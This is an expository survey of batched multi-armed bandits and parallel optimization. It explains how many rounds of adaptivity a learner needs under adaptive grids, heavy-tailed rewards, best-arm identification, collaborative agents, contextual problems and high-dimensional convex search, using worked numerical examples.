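The proof for static grids works by finding a bad round in the schedule and choosing the gap to match it. An adaptive learner has no fixed schedule. It sets its round boundaries using earlier results, and those results depend on the problem instance, including the gap.

Gao and colleagues point out that the proof already fails if the learner picks its schedule at random. Suppose the learner has a million trials and two rounds, and tosses a coin to decide whether the first round has 1,000 trials or 250,000. If the gap is 0.5, the short first round loses about 250 and the long one 62,500. If the gap is 0.02, the short one leads to an expected loss of about 7,500 and the long one to only 2,500. The most damaging gap depends on the toss, so a gap chosen to cause a large loss under one schedule may cause little under the other.

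The fix is to choose the hard problem after seeing the learner's policy. This is fair because a worst-case guarantee has to hold on every problem, including one chosen based on the policy. The proof has four steps.

Gao and colleagues place fixed marks at the boundaries of the minimax grid, whatever boundaries the learner uses. For four rounds and a million trials, the marks are near 1,585, 63,100, 398,000 and 1,000,000. Gao and colleagues call round j bad if it starts before mark j − 1 and ends at or after mark j. Every run has at least one bad round. The last round ends at the last mark, so at least one round ends at or after its own mark. The first round to do so is bad, because the previous round ended before its mark. For example, if an adaptive learner ends its rounds at 500, 40,000, 450,000 and 1,000,000, the third round is bad because it starts before 63,100 and ends after 398,000.

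For each j, the proof uses a set of problems whose gap is too small to detect by mark j − 1. A bad round starts before that mark, so the learner commits to the round without being able to detect the gap.

**Finding the likely bad round.** The learner chooses where round j will end when the round starts, so whether round j is bad is settled before mark j − 1. At that point the learner still can't tell the problems for round j from a common reference problem, so round j is bad about as often in those problems as in the reference problem. In the reference problem, the M rounds' probabilities of being bad add up to at least 1. Gao and colleagues show that the sum is still at least ½ when each round's probability is measured in its own set of problems. At least one round is therefore bad with probability 1/(2M) or more in its own set.

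Once the policy is known, we can pick the problems for a particular round. If that round is bad, the learner has to choose arms up to mark j without enough information to find the best one. Its regret is then of the same order as on a static grid, apart from factors of M.

The proof loses two such factors. One comes from the probability, since the chosen round may be bad only once in 2M runs. The other comes from the gap. It has to be smaller by a factor of M, so that the small differences between the problems don't add up over M rounds and spoil the third step. The resulting lower bound is

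√K × T^(1/(2−2^(1−M)))/(576M²).

The gap-dependent bound loses the same factor of M². Neither loss changes the order of the number of rounds, because M is at most of order log T in any case of interest, so the factor is at most a power of log T. With adaptive grids, a learner still needs on the order of log log T rounds for the minimax benchmark and log T/log log T for the gap-dependent one. Choosing widths from the data can improve how regret depends on the gaps of the individual arms, as Esfandiari and colleagues showed, but it doesn't improve the power of T.

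Gao and colleagues called removing the factor of M² an "outstanding open question", and later papers with similar proofs have not removed it. *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* (2021) studies a continuous space of arms in which nearby arms have similar rewards, and its lower bound for adaptive grids is also weaker by a factor of the number of rounds squared. The lower bound in *Memory–Batch Tradeoffs in Lipschitz Bandits* (August 2026) is weaker by the same factor. The bound in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) is weaker by an unspecified power of M.

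The proof in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* is simpler than the original and uses fewer hard problems. It too loses a factor of M², where M is the number of rounds, for very smooth reward functions, and a factor of M to a power between 1 and 2 for rougher ones. Both factors of M in the original proof come from allowing for M possible bad rounds, so they may be an artifact of the method rather than a real advantage of adaptive schedules, but nobody has settled this.

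These adaptive bounds concern expected regret, which could be high only because of rare runs with very large regret. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* partly addresses this by proving that regret of the same order occurs with a probability of nearly 1/(11M). This is a weaker guarantee than the one for a constant number of static rounds, where the probability is at least ¾. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the probability is also constant for adaptive schedules.

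### Rewards with extreme values

The calculations so far assume normally distributed rewards. Some real outcomes, such as medical costs or financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning they occasionally take extreme values that can dominate an average. *Robust Batched Bandits* (Guo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the heavier the tails, the fewer rounds a learner needs to match the minimax benchmark.

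The tails of the reward distribution are measured by a number ε between 0 and 1 for which the average of |reward − mean|^(1+ε) is assumed to be finite and below a known limit. When ε is 1, the variance is finite. Smaller values allow more extreme outliers. The learner replaces the ordinary average with a more robust estimate. For example, it can split an arm's results into groups, average each group and take the median of those averages. The error after n trials then shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is n^(−1/2) for ε = 1 but only n^(−1/3) for ε = ½.

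A hard case of the kind they use shows why learning is slow. Suppose ε = ½ and both arms nearly always pay nothing. On average, one pays 100 once in every 2,000 trials, and the other pays 100 once in every 1,000. Their means are 0.05 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.05. If rewards were normally distributed, a learner could begin to detect this gap after about 400 trials. In this case, the learner will usually have seen no payment from either arm after 400 trials, and it needs several thousand.

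The best schedule follows from the same balancing rule as the minimax grid. Each boundary is now proportional to the previous one raised to the power ε/(1+ε), instead of its square root. An extra round therefore shrinks the remaining penalty in the exponent by a larger factor, about 3 for ε = ½ compared with 2 for ε = 1. The number of rounds needed is of order

log log T/log((1+ε)/ε).

For ε = ½, this is about 63% of the number for ε = 1. The table shows the effect for a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures in brackets give each regret relative to that of a fully adaptive learner facing the same kind of rewards.

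| Rounds | Worst-case regret, finite variance (ε = 1) | Worst-case regret, heavier tails (ε = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 (10 times) | 31,600 (3.2 times) |
| 3 | 2,680 (2.7 times) | 14,300 (1.4 times) |
| 4 | 1,585 (1.6 times) | 11,200 (1.1 times) |
| Fully adaptive | 1,000 | 10,000 |

When rewards have heavy tails, the learner loses more reward with any number of rounds. But a fully adaptive learner also does badly, so there is less to gain from adapting often. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* finds a similar pattern when the arms form a continuous space. Rougher reward functions are harder to learn but need fewer rounds, because each round has to be larger to reveal anything.

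The number of rounds needed for the gap-dependent bound stays at about log T, however heavy the tails of the reward distribution are. Heavier tails increase the number of trials needed to detect a gap, but on a geometric grid of M rounds, the next round boundary still comes at most T^(1/M) times later than the ideal moment.

Guo and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same powers of T for static grids. For adaptive grids, their minimax bound is weaker by a factor of M² when ε = 1, and by less when ε is smaller. Their gap-dependent bound is weaker by a factor of M³. They report no simulations, and their method requires the learner to know ε in advance.

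### What the lower limit assumes

In the two-world argument, the learner fixes its schedule before the gap is chosen. A learner who already knows the gap Δ needs only two rounds. Perchet and colleagues make the first round just long enough to detect the gap, which takes on the order of log(TΔ²)/Δ² trials, and then use the better-looking arm for the second.

Suppose the gap is known to be 0.1 and there are a million trials. If the learner divides a first round of 4,500 trials evenly between the two arms, it loses 225. It then has about a 0.04% chance of choosing the wrong arm for the remaining trials, which adds about 40 to the expected loss. The total of 265 is close to the 2 log(T)/Δ ≈ 276 that a good sequential learner loses if it doesn't know the gap.

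Rough knowledge of the gap also helps. A learner with two rounds can make the first one long enough to detect the smallest gap it considers plausible. If the true gap is r times larger, the first round is about r² times longer than necessary, and regret is about r² times that of a fully adaptive learner. This multiple is at most about 4 when the learner knows the gap to within a factor of 2, but it can reach 10,000 when the learner knows the gap only to within a factor of 100, and extra rounds then become valuable.

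*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* gives a related result for a learner who doesn't know how often the arms are nearly tied. If the number of rounds is a small enough multiple of log log T, this learner's regret exceeds that of a learner who does know by more than any fixed power of log T.

Computing power alone doesn't lower the limit, since the model already allows unlimited computation. It can reduce the number of rounds only if it gives the learner knowledge that the learner doesn't have in the model. For instance, a reliable simulation might show, before the first trial, roughly how large the gap is.

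The argument also depends on counting the reward lost in every trial. A long first round is a problem because half of its trials may go to a much worse arm. If those losses didn't matter, a learner could run one round that tries every arm equally often and then choose the best, so the lower limit of log log T rounds would no longer apply.

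## How many rounds are needed when only the final choice matters?

If only the final choice matters and the learner can run unlimited trials, it can find the best arm on a finite list in one round by trying every arm equally often. A larger round makes a mistake less likely, and its only drawback is the extra trials. The lower limits therefore describe how many more trials a learner needs when it has fewer rounds. This assumes that the list of arms is complete at the start, so it fails when early results determine which arms can be tried later.

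Bandit theorists call problems of this kind *pure exploration*. Screening compounds for a new drug is an example, because a weak compound that fails in a test tube harms nobody and the laboratory cares only about which compound it takes forward.

*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the problem. In the *fixed-budget* form, the number of trials is set in advance, for example by a grant that pays for 2,000 assays, and the learner tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. In the *fixed-confidence* form, the acceptable chance of error, δ, is set in advance, and the learner tries to use as few trials as possible. A manager who will accept a 5% risk of picking the wrong compound sets δ = 0.05.

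In one round, a learner with K arms needs about log(K/δ)/Δ² trials of each to find one whose mean is within Δ of the best. K is inside the logarithm because all K averages must be accurate at once. According to *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026), the best fully adaptive methods need about log(1/δ)/Δ² trials per arm in the worst case. Adapting therefore saves only a logarithmic factor on the hardest problems.

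### What a second round saves

The hardest problems are those where every other arm is nearly as good as the best. Adapting saves far more samples when most of the other arms are clearly worse.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidates. One is the best, 10 trail it by 0.01 and 989 trail it by 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 trials per candidate. With one round, the laboratory doesn't know which candidates are close to the best, so it has to test all 1,000 of them 10,000 times each, which takes 10,000,000 trials.

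With two rounds, the learner can first test every candidate 100 times, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.1. This takes 100,000 trials and leaves 11 candidates. Testing each remaining candidate 10,000 times takes another 110,000 trials, for a total of 210,000. A fully adaptive learner would need about 209,000, so a third round would reduce the total only slightly.

Constant and logarithmic factors raise these totals more than tenfold. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, a single round needs roughly 130,000 trials of each arm to keep the chance of error below 5%. One round would still need many times as many trials as two rounds would.

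The laboratory also has to know roughly where to set the cutoff after the first round. If the other 999 candidates were each 0.01 worse than the best, testing each candidate 100 times would rule out almost none of them, and the second round would need the full 10,000,000 trials.

### The worst case and log-star

How many rounds does it take to capture the logarithmic saving that remains in the worst case? Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, answered this for coins with unknown biases, where the aim is to find the most biased coin. Each coin is an arm. With M rounds, the number of tosses needed is of order

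(K/Δ²) × log log … log K,

where the logarithm is taken M times and a result below 1 counts as 1. For a fixed chance of error, the table shows this last factor with logarithms to base 2.

| Rounds | 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 |

The factor disappears entirely with *log-star* of K rounds, written log* K. This is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm of K before the result is 1 or less. For K = 65,536, the results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* K is 4. It is at most 5 for every K up to 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that five rounds are enough for any realistic problem. Earlier methods needed about log K rounds.

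The method drops a larger fraction of the arms in each round. Suppose there are 65,536 arms and three rounds, and ignore constants and the allowance for error. In the first round, the learner tries each arm 2/Δ² times and keeps the best quarter. In the second, it tries each of the 16,385 survivors 3.8/Δ² times and keeps one in fourteen. In the third, it tries each of the remaining 1,171 arms about 10/Δ² times and picks the best. The total is about 205,000/Δ² trials, compared with 1,050,000/Δ² in one round. The learner misjudges many inferior arms in the early rounds, but this does no harm as long as the best arm survives and the list shrinks enough.

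The learner has to know a lower limit for the gap Δ. If that limit is a tenth of the true gap, the method uses a hundred times as many trials as necessary.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that log-star rounds are necessary, up to a much smaller term, for a learner limited to the order of K/Δ² trials. However, their lower bound on the number of trials contains a factor of 1/M⁴. With four rounds, this factor divides the bound by 256, but adapting can reduce the number of trials by at most a factor of about 20 with a million arms. The result shows that the number of rounds must eventually grow, but it sets no useful minimum for a practical study. The upper bound is more informative because it shows that the second round achieves most of the possible saving.

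### Removing one round at a time

The proof of the lower bound uses *round elimination*, which shows that a good method with M rounds would yield a good method with M − 1 rounds for a slightly smaller problem. Repeating this step would yield a one-round method that performs better than any one-round method can.

In the hard problem, one arm chosen at random has mean p + Δ and all the others have mean p. For two rounds, the argument has three steps:

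1. A single trial in the first round reveals very little about which arm is best. The learner has only a 1 in K chance of trying the right arm, and even then the result carries information of order Δ². A round of s trials therefore reveals on the order of sΔ²/K bits.
2. Suppose the learner has far fewer than (K/Δ²) log log K trials. The first round then reveals far less than log log K bits. Since a bit of information roughly halves the number of candidates, the best arm is still hidden in a pool of almost K arms, all about equally likely. The pool is smaller than K by at most a small power of log K.
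3. The learner has one round left to search this pool. A one-round search of almost K arms takes nearly (K/Δ²) log K trials, which is far more than the learner has.

With more rounds, the second step leaves a smaller copy of the original problem. A learner given a new problem of that size could skip the first round, pretend that it gave the same uninformative results, and follow the method from the second round on. Each step removes one round and replaces log log K with log K, or log log log K with log log K, and so on.

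### Dividing the search among many agents

Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, asked how much faster a team can find the best arm if its members seldom share results. Each of the team's N agents runs one trial per unit of time. The agents exchange results only between rounds, but each can adapt to its own results within a round. This gives the team more freedom than a batched learner, so impossibility results for the team also apply to a batched learner with the same number of exchanges.

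The *speedup* is the time that the best single agent would take, divided by the time the team takes to reach the same chance of error. With a fixed time budget and M rounds, Tao and colleagues achieve a speedup of about

N^((M−1)/M),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Speedup with 100 agents | Speedup with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 63 | 4,000 |

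A team with one round never exchanges results, so every agent has to solve the whole problem alone. With two rounds, the agents exchange results once, and 10,000 of them are about as fast as 100 agents in constant contact. A search that would take one agent 10,000 days takes the 10,000 agents 100 days in two rounds and 10 days in four, not counting time spent exchanging results.

The method first divides the arms at random among the N agents, and each agent looks for the best arm in its own group. This is quick because the agent whose group contains the best arm has to rule out only about 1/N of the other arms. A single agent working alone would need roughly H trials, where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over all inferior arms. Karpov, Zhang and Zhou (2020) explain in *Collaborative Top Distribution Identifications with Limited Interaction* that the same sum over the best arm's group is about H/N on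 average. Other agents may put forward poor arms, but the best arm will probably be among the N finalists.

The team then shortens the list by the same factor in each round. With 10,000 agents and four rounds, it goes from 10,000 arms to 1,000, 100, 10 and finally 1. To cut a list of s arms to s′, the team needs about H/s′ trials of each arm. That is enough to detect any gap larger than √(s′/H), and fewer than s′ inferior arms can have smaller gaps, since otherwise their contributions would add up to more than H. The N agents share these trials, so the round takes

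(s/s′) × H/N

units of time. Perfect cooperation would take H/N, so shortening the list tenfold in one round makes the team ten times slower than that. In general the penalty is N^(1/M), which falls to about 2.7 when M is ln N, or about nine rounds for 10,000 agents. This basic version needs one more exchange than the formula allows, and Tao and colleagues remove it with a refinement.

A penalty of the same form appears when a learner must find one prediction rule that works for k data sources. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that if a perfect rule exists, the number of samples grows like k raised to a power of order 1/M.

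### Why nearly full speedup takes more rounds

A team of N agents with a fixed time budget needs at least on the order of ln N/ln ln N rounds to come within logarithmic factors of the full N-fold speedup. For 10,000 agents, ln N is 9.2 and ln N/ln ln N is 4.1, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

Tao and colleagues prove this with a pyramid of arms. They can't use Agarwal and colleagues' hard problem, because adapting saves only a logarithmic factor on it. Suppose the pyramid has 1,000,000 arms that trail the best by 0.1, 10,000 that trail it by 0.01 and 100 that trail it by 0.001. Ignoring constants, each level takes 100 million trials to rule out, so a fully adaptive learner needs about 300 million in total.

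If a learner uses all 300 million trials in the first round, each arm gets about 300, which is enough to remove the bottom level but not to separate the other two. The next 300 million trials give each remaining arm about 30,000, which removes only the middle level. Removing both upper levels in one round would take about 10 billion trials. Each level therefore takes a round, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of arms.

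The formal proof again removes one round at a time, since the arms that survive the first round form a pyramid with one level fewer. The results of the first round slightly distort this smaller pyramid, so Tao and colleagues prove the step for a class of similar pyramids. They also reveal the exact means of some arms to the learner, which simplifies the analysis and can only help the learner.

Adapting within a round helps the agents little if there are fewer arms than agents. Each agent then sees so few results that they look almost like tosses of a fair coin. Its choices could therefore almost have been planned from random numbers before the round. This argument fails when there are many more arms than agents, which is why the limit depends on the number of agents.

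### When the difficulty is unknown

A team that must reach a fixed confidence level has to decide when it has enough data. Tao and colleagues show that the team then needs about ln(1/Δ) rounds, up to smaller factors, to get nearly full speedup, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms. For a gap of 0.01, ln(1/Δ) is about 4.6.

A simpler problem is to decide whether a single arm's mean is above or below ½ when the size of the difference is unknown. An efficient team should finish in about 100 trials if the difference is 0.1, so its first round can't be much longer than that. If the difference is 0.01 or 0.001, those 100 trials can't show which. The second round therefore can't be much longer than 10,000 trials, in case the difference is 0.01. If it is 0.001, the team needs a third round. When the difference is very small, a team with the right time budget needs fewer rounds, because it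 can infer from the budget how hard the problem is.

Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, proved a lower bound of this kind for each individual problem, whereas earlier bounds showed only that some hard problem exists. Theirs also covers other questions, such as which arms have means above a given threshold. They measure a problem's difficulty by a number T*, defined so that an ideal learner needs about T* log(1/δ) trials. Let T_min be the difficulty of the easiest problem on which the learner has to be efficient. The number of rounds then has to grow roughly like

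ln(T*/T_min),

divided by a term that depends on the logarithms of several quantities, including the number of arms and the spread of the gaps.

Their algorithm, Phased Explore then Track, comes close to this. In each phase, the learner first samples all arms equally. It then works out how many trials would settle the question for any set of means consistent with its estimates. If the number fits the budget for that phase, the learner runs one final round designed for the purpose. Otherwise it doubles the budget and explores further. For best-arm identification, the expected number of rounds is at most

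log₂(T*/T₀) + 5,

where T₀ is the learner's initial guess at the difficulty. If the true difficulty is 1,000 times the guess, this gives 15 rounds. If it is 16 times the guess, the limit is 9, and a learner who knows the difficulty exactly needs at most 5.

The lower bound is much weaker at practical sizes. For two arms, a 5% chance of error and a problem 10,000 times as hard as the easiest one, the theorem's constants give a minimum of less than one round. The theorem shows how the number of rounds grows as the range of possible difficulties widens, while the round counts for actual studies come from the algorithm.

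The algorithm also uses more trials than necessary when there are many arms, because it explores all of them equally. In simulations with ten arms and a 5% chance of error, it still used fewer trials than the method in *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), and both used a similarly small number of rounds.

### When three rounds are enough

Jin and colleagues proved that three rounds are enough, on average, to match the best possible number of trials as δ approaches zero. This is consistent with a lower bound that grows with difficulty because the result depends on demanding near certainty. As δ shrinks, the final confirmation takes more and more trials, so a long exploratory round becomes a negligible part of the total. The same happens in the regret problem when the horizon grows without limit.

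For an ordinary value of δ, exploration makes up a large part of the total, so the learner can't explore as freely. Jin and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, which uses on the order of log(1/Δ) rounds. Several earlier methods had limits on trials and rounds that applied only when they found the right arm, and they could run indefinitely if they dropped the best arm by mistake. The new algorithm checks whether it has dropped the best arm, so its limits hold on average over all runs.

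### Small studies with a fixed budget

With only two arms, a second round may bring no benefit. If rewards are normally distributed with equal variance and the budget is large, the best design is to divide the trials evenly in one round, because there are no other arms to which the learner could usefully move trials. In the regret problem, by contrast, the learner needs log log T rounds even with two arms.

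Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, show that the situation changes with three arms. In one of their designs, the learner divides the first K/(2(K−1)) of the trials evenly among all K arms, drops the arm with the lowest average and divides the remaining trials among the other arms. The first round uses three quarters of the trials with three arms and about 56% with ten.

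They prove that, for three or more arms, the expected loss from the final choice shrinks at a faster exponential rate under suitable elimination designs than under a single even round as the budget grows. This holds on every problem, and the designs require no prior knowledge of the gaps. The result applies to large budgets, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement in a small trial.

With a fixed budget, it is harder to define how many rounds a learner needs to match the best adaptive design. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* proves that with three or more arms and a broad class of reward distributions, no single algorithm achieves the best possible error rate on every problem. The number of rounds needed therefore depends on which benchmark researchers choose.

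### Choosing more than one thing

A learner may need more rounds if it has to find several good arms. Karpov and colleagues study teams that look for the best m arms under a fixed time budget. For a single best arm, two rounds give a speedup of about √N. For the best m, the same speedup takes at least on the order of log(log m/log N) rounds, which grows without limit as m grows. Dividing the arms at random no longer works as well, because an agent can't determine how many of the top m are in its own group, so it has no reliable cutoff until the agents have compared results.

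In *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration*, Peng and Yang (2026) consider a decision with many components, each with its own list of alternatives. Only a limited number of components matter, and one noisy measurement can test changes to several at once. This saves measurements but can hide effects, because a change that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1 cancel out when tested together. In the worst case they study, each extra round again removes one logarithm from the number of measurements, until the required confidence sets the limit.

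In a comparison on 1,200 simulated problems, four rounds succeeded on 1,070 and two rounds on 779, with the same number of measurements and the same rule for turning data into a decision. Only the four-round version succeeded on 320 of the problems, and only the two-round version on 29. In a separate test with a small budget, changing only the decision rule raised the number of successes from 6 to 214 out of 256 on identical measurements. Better analysis of the same data can therefore sometimes matter as much as more rounds.

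## How does the count change with many dimensions, unknown structure or little memory?

On the order of log log T rounds are enough for a plain list of arms, however long. The same is true of many problems with infinitely many arms, or with a best arm that differs from case to case, as long as the number of dimensions is fixed. A learner needs many more rounds if it can't keep full records between rounds, or if each discovery only shows where to look for the next one, as in some high-dimensional searches.

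### Smooth functions

Suppose an engineer is tuning a machine-learning model whose settings, such as the learning rate, can each take any value in a range. Each trial trains the model with one combination of values, or arm, and measures its accuracy. The engineer can't try infinitely many arms, so they have to assume that similar arms give similar results. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, study this problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every arm, including untested ones.

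The margin of error depends on which settings the learner has tested, but not on the results, so the learner can plan a whole round in advance. It picks the setting with the largest margin, works out how much a test there would shrink the margins nearby, and repeats until the round is full. When the results arrive, the learner drops the clearly worse settings, as in BaSE, and plans the next round for the rest.

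As in the minimax grid, each width is √(T × the previous width), starting from 1. The method takes at most ⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 1 rounds, and a million trials take five.

Adding dimensions raises the regret but not the number of rounds. The table applies Li and Scarlett's formulas to a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It uses a common smoothness assumption, the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, which corresponds roughly to twice-differentiable functions. The figures in brackets compare each regret with that of a fully adaptive learner.

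| Rounds | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,200 (5.4 times) | 139,000 (1.4 times) |
| 3 | 5,900 (1.9 times) | 106,000 (1.1 times) |
| Fully adaptive | 3,200 | 100,000 |

In ten dimensions, a learner with two rounds does almost as well as a fully adaptive one, but only because both do badly. The same happens with heavy-tailed rewards.

These results assume that the number of dimensions, d, stays fixed as T grows. For the smoothest functions Li and Scarlett consider, the regret bound is √T multiplied by (log T)^(d/2). With ten dimensions and a million trials, the bound is about 500 times the number of trials, so it guarantees nothing.

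*Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* shows that order log log T rounds are also enough under the weaker assumption that the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the setting.

### When the best arm varies from case to case

A doctor choosing between two treatments can see each patient's age and test results, and the better treatment may depend on them. Bandit theorists call this a *contextual* problem and measure regret against the best choice for each patient.

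The method in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* divides the patients into groups with similar characteristics and compares the treatments within each group. After each round, it splits the groups where the comparison was inconclusive. For example, one treatment might be better for everyone under 40, while the group aged 40 to 60 needs to be split further. With on the order of log log T rounds, the method matches the regret of a fully adaptive learner.

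The best schedule depends on how often the treatments are nearly tied. With a *margin parameter* of α, the share of patients for whom the gap is positive but smaller than δ is at most of order δ^α. If α = 1, halving δ halves this limit. If α = 0, there may be any number of near-ties. If α is large enough, the gap can't fall below some fixed size for anyone.

A fully adaptive learner doesn't need to know α, because it can keep sampling each group until the answer is clear. A learner with few rounds has to choose the first round's width before seeing any results. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* compares the regret of a learner that doesn't know α with the regret of one that does, when both have the same number of rounds. For any fixed number of rounds, the ratio of the first regret to the second grows like a power of T.

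With a million patients, one relevant characteristic and two rounds, the best first round has about 4,000 patients if α = 1, and the regret is also about 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If one treatment is better by a fixed margin for everyone, a handful of patients is enough for the first round. A learner who doesn't know which case applies can limit the worst ratio of its regret to the lowest regret possible if it knew the case by using about 28 patients in the first round. Its regret is then 28 instead of about 1 in the fixed-margin case, and 110,000 instead of 4,000 when α = 1, which is about 28 times as much as necessary in both cases.

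Solving the paper's equations for more rounds, and for patients with ten relevant characteristics, gives these ratios:

| Rounds | One characteristic | Ten characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 31 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

With M rounds, the proofs leave factors as large as M⁵ log T undetermined, so the table shows how quickly the penalty falls but not its size.

The penalty disappears, up to logarithmic factors, once the learner has a large enough multiple of log log T rounds. That multiple depends on d, the number of characteristics. The penalty is a power of T, and when rewards vary at a limited rate, each further round eventually shrinks the exponent by a third with one characteristic but only by about a twelfth with ten. The number of rounds needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to both d and log log T.

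### Noisy searches in d dimensions

The number of rounds also depends on the dimension when only the final choice matters but the options form a continuous space. A standard example is finding the lowest point of a *convex* function, which is shaped like a bowl. A straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface.

Duchi, Ruan and Yun (2018), in *Minimax Bounds on Stochastic Batched Convex Optimization*, study how well a learner can minimize a convex function in d dimensions using M rounds of n queries. Each query returns a noisy measurement of the function's value or slope at a chosen point. They prove that on the order of d log log n rounds are enough to nearly match the accuracy of a fully sequential method. With ten dimensions and a million queries per round, d ln ln n is about 26, which must be multiplied by an unspecified constant. With fewer rounds,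 the guaranteed accuracy may get exponentially worse as d increases, which doesn't happen with a sequential method.

Duchi and colleagues also prove lower bounds on any method's error after M rounds. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) reports that these bounds shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. They therefore place little restriction on a search in thousands of dimensions, where a useful bound requires a different argument.

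### Directions that stay hidden

A search in many dimensions can require many rounds even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a learner wants to find the lowest point of a convex function within a ball of radius 1. The function's slope never exceeds 1, but it may have sharp creases. Each query returns the exact height and slope at one point.

With one query per round, the learner can use *gradient descent*, which repeatedly steps downhill. It comes within ε of the minimum after order 1/ε² rounds, or about 100 rounds for an error of 0.1. No sequential method has a better worst case, up to a constant factor, until the number of rounds reaches about d, the number of dimensions.

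Nemirovski showed in 1994 that making *polynomially many* queries at once in each round (any fixed power of d, such as d² or d¹⁰) brings no improvement beyond constant factors for about the first d^(1/3) rounds. His proof used a different way of measuring distance. Balkanski and Singer, who didn't know of his work at the time, used a similar construction to prove the result for ordinary distance. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2021) then extended the range to about √d rounds in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*. In a million dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this extends the range from about 100 rounds to about 1,000.

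The proofs use a function built from N random directions, all at right angles to one another and unknown to the learner. To find the height at a point, measure how far the point extends along each direction, subtract a small handicap that grows from one direction to the next, and take the largest result:

height at x = max over i of (v_i · x − iγ),

where v_i is the i-th direction and γ is the size of one handicap step. The lowest points lie backwards along all N directions at once, so the learner has to find every direction to get there.

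A query reveals only the direction that gives the largest result. At first the learner knows none of the directions, so its queries extend almost no distance along any of them. The handicaps then determine which direction gives the largest result, and the learner sees only the first. Once it knows the first direction, it can move backwards along it so that the next queries reveal the second, and each round reveals one new direction in this way.

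More queries in a round help only if one of them happens to extend far along a hidden direction. In a million dimensions, a random point at distance 1 from the centre typically extends about 0.001 along any given direction. The best of a trillion random guesses reaches only about 0.007, and reaching 0.1 would take more than 10^2,000 guesses. So a handicap step slightly larger than 0.007 makes a trillion simultaneous queries nearly useless.

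The handicaps also limit N, the number of directions the function can contain. The minimum is about 1/√N below the height at the centre, and the last handicap, Nγ, must be smaller than this difference. Since γ must be of order 1/√d, this gives N^(3/2) < √d, so N can be at most about d^(1/3).

Bubeck and colleagues get further by adding a second function, which they call a wall. The wall is higher than the first function at most of the points farther than δ from the centre, and its height there reveals almost nothing about the hidden directions. The learner therefore has to make its informative queries near the centre, where points have smaller components along every direction. This allows the handicap step to shrink to about δ/√d. The wall must not cover the true minimum, so δ must be at least about √(N/d). With δ at that minimum, the step is about √N/d, and the condition Nγ < 1/√N becomes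 N² < d. The function can therefore contain about √d hidden directions.

The constants in these proofs make the proven limits much lower than 1,000 rounds. In a million dimensions, the formula from Balkanski and Singer gives a positive minimum error only for the first ten rounds. The conditions in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem allow fewer than ten rounds if the learner makes a million queries in each. The figure of 1,000 describes how the limit grows with d, and nobody has proved that a learner needs that many rounds in a million dimensions.

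After about √d rounds, parallel queries begin to help. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright introduced randomized smoothing in 2012 to take advantage of them. It averages the function over random nearby points, which rounds off the creases. The table compares four methods for a million dimensions and an error of 0.0001, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Queries per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
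| Gradient descent | 1 | 100,000,000 |
| Centre of gravity | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Randomized smoothing | many | 316,000 |
| Bubeck and colleagues' method | about 10^14 | 46,000 |

Bubeck and colleagues' method also averages over nearby points, but uses the queries to build a more detailed local model of the function. It needs about one twentieth as many rounds as the best sequential method in the table, but makes a hundred trillion queries in each round. They conjecture that no method with polynomially many queries per round can reach this accuracy in fewer rounds, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

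Unlike the limits for bandits, these limits depend on restricting the number of queries per round. With unlimited queries, a learner could test a fine grid of points in one round and choose the point with the lowest value. But for an error of 0.1, a grid that comes close enough to every point in the ball would need at least 10^d points.

### One dimension compared with many

If the function isn't convex, finding its lowest point may be hopeless, so researchers usually look for a point where it is nearly level. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) studies this task for functions that may have creases and several valleys but can't curve downwards too sharply. In high enough dimensions, the task takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, even with polynomially many queries per round. Here ε is the steepest slope that still counts as nearly level.

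On a line, the number falls to order

1 + log(1/ε²)/log(P + 1),

where P is the number of queries per round and the other features of the problem are set to 1. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, a high-dimensional search takes 100 million rounds. A search on a line takes about 14 rounds with one query in each and 3 with 99.

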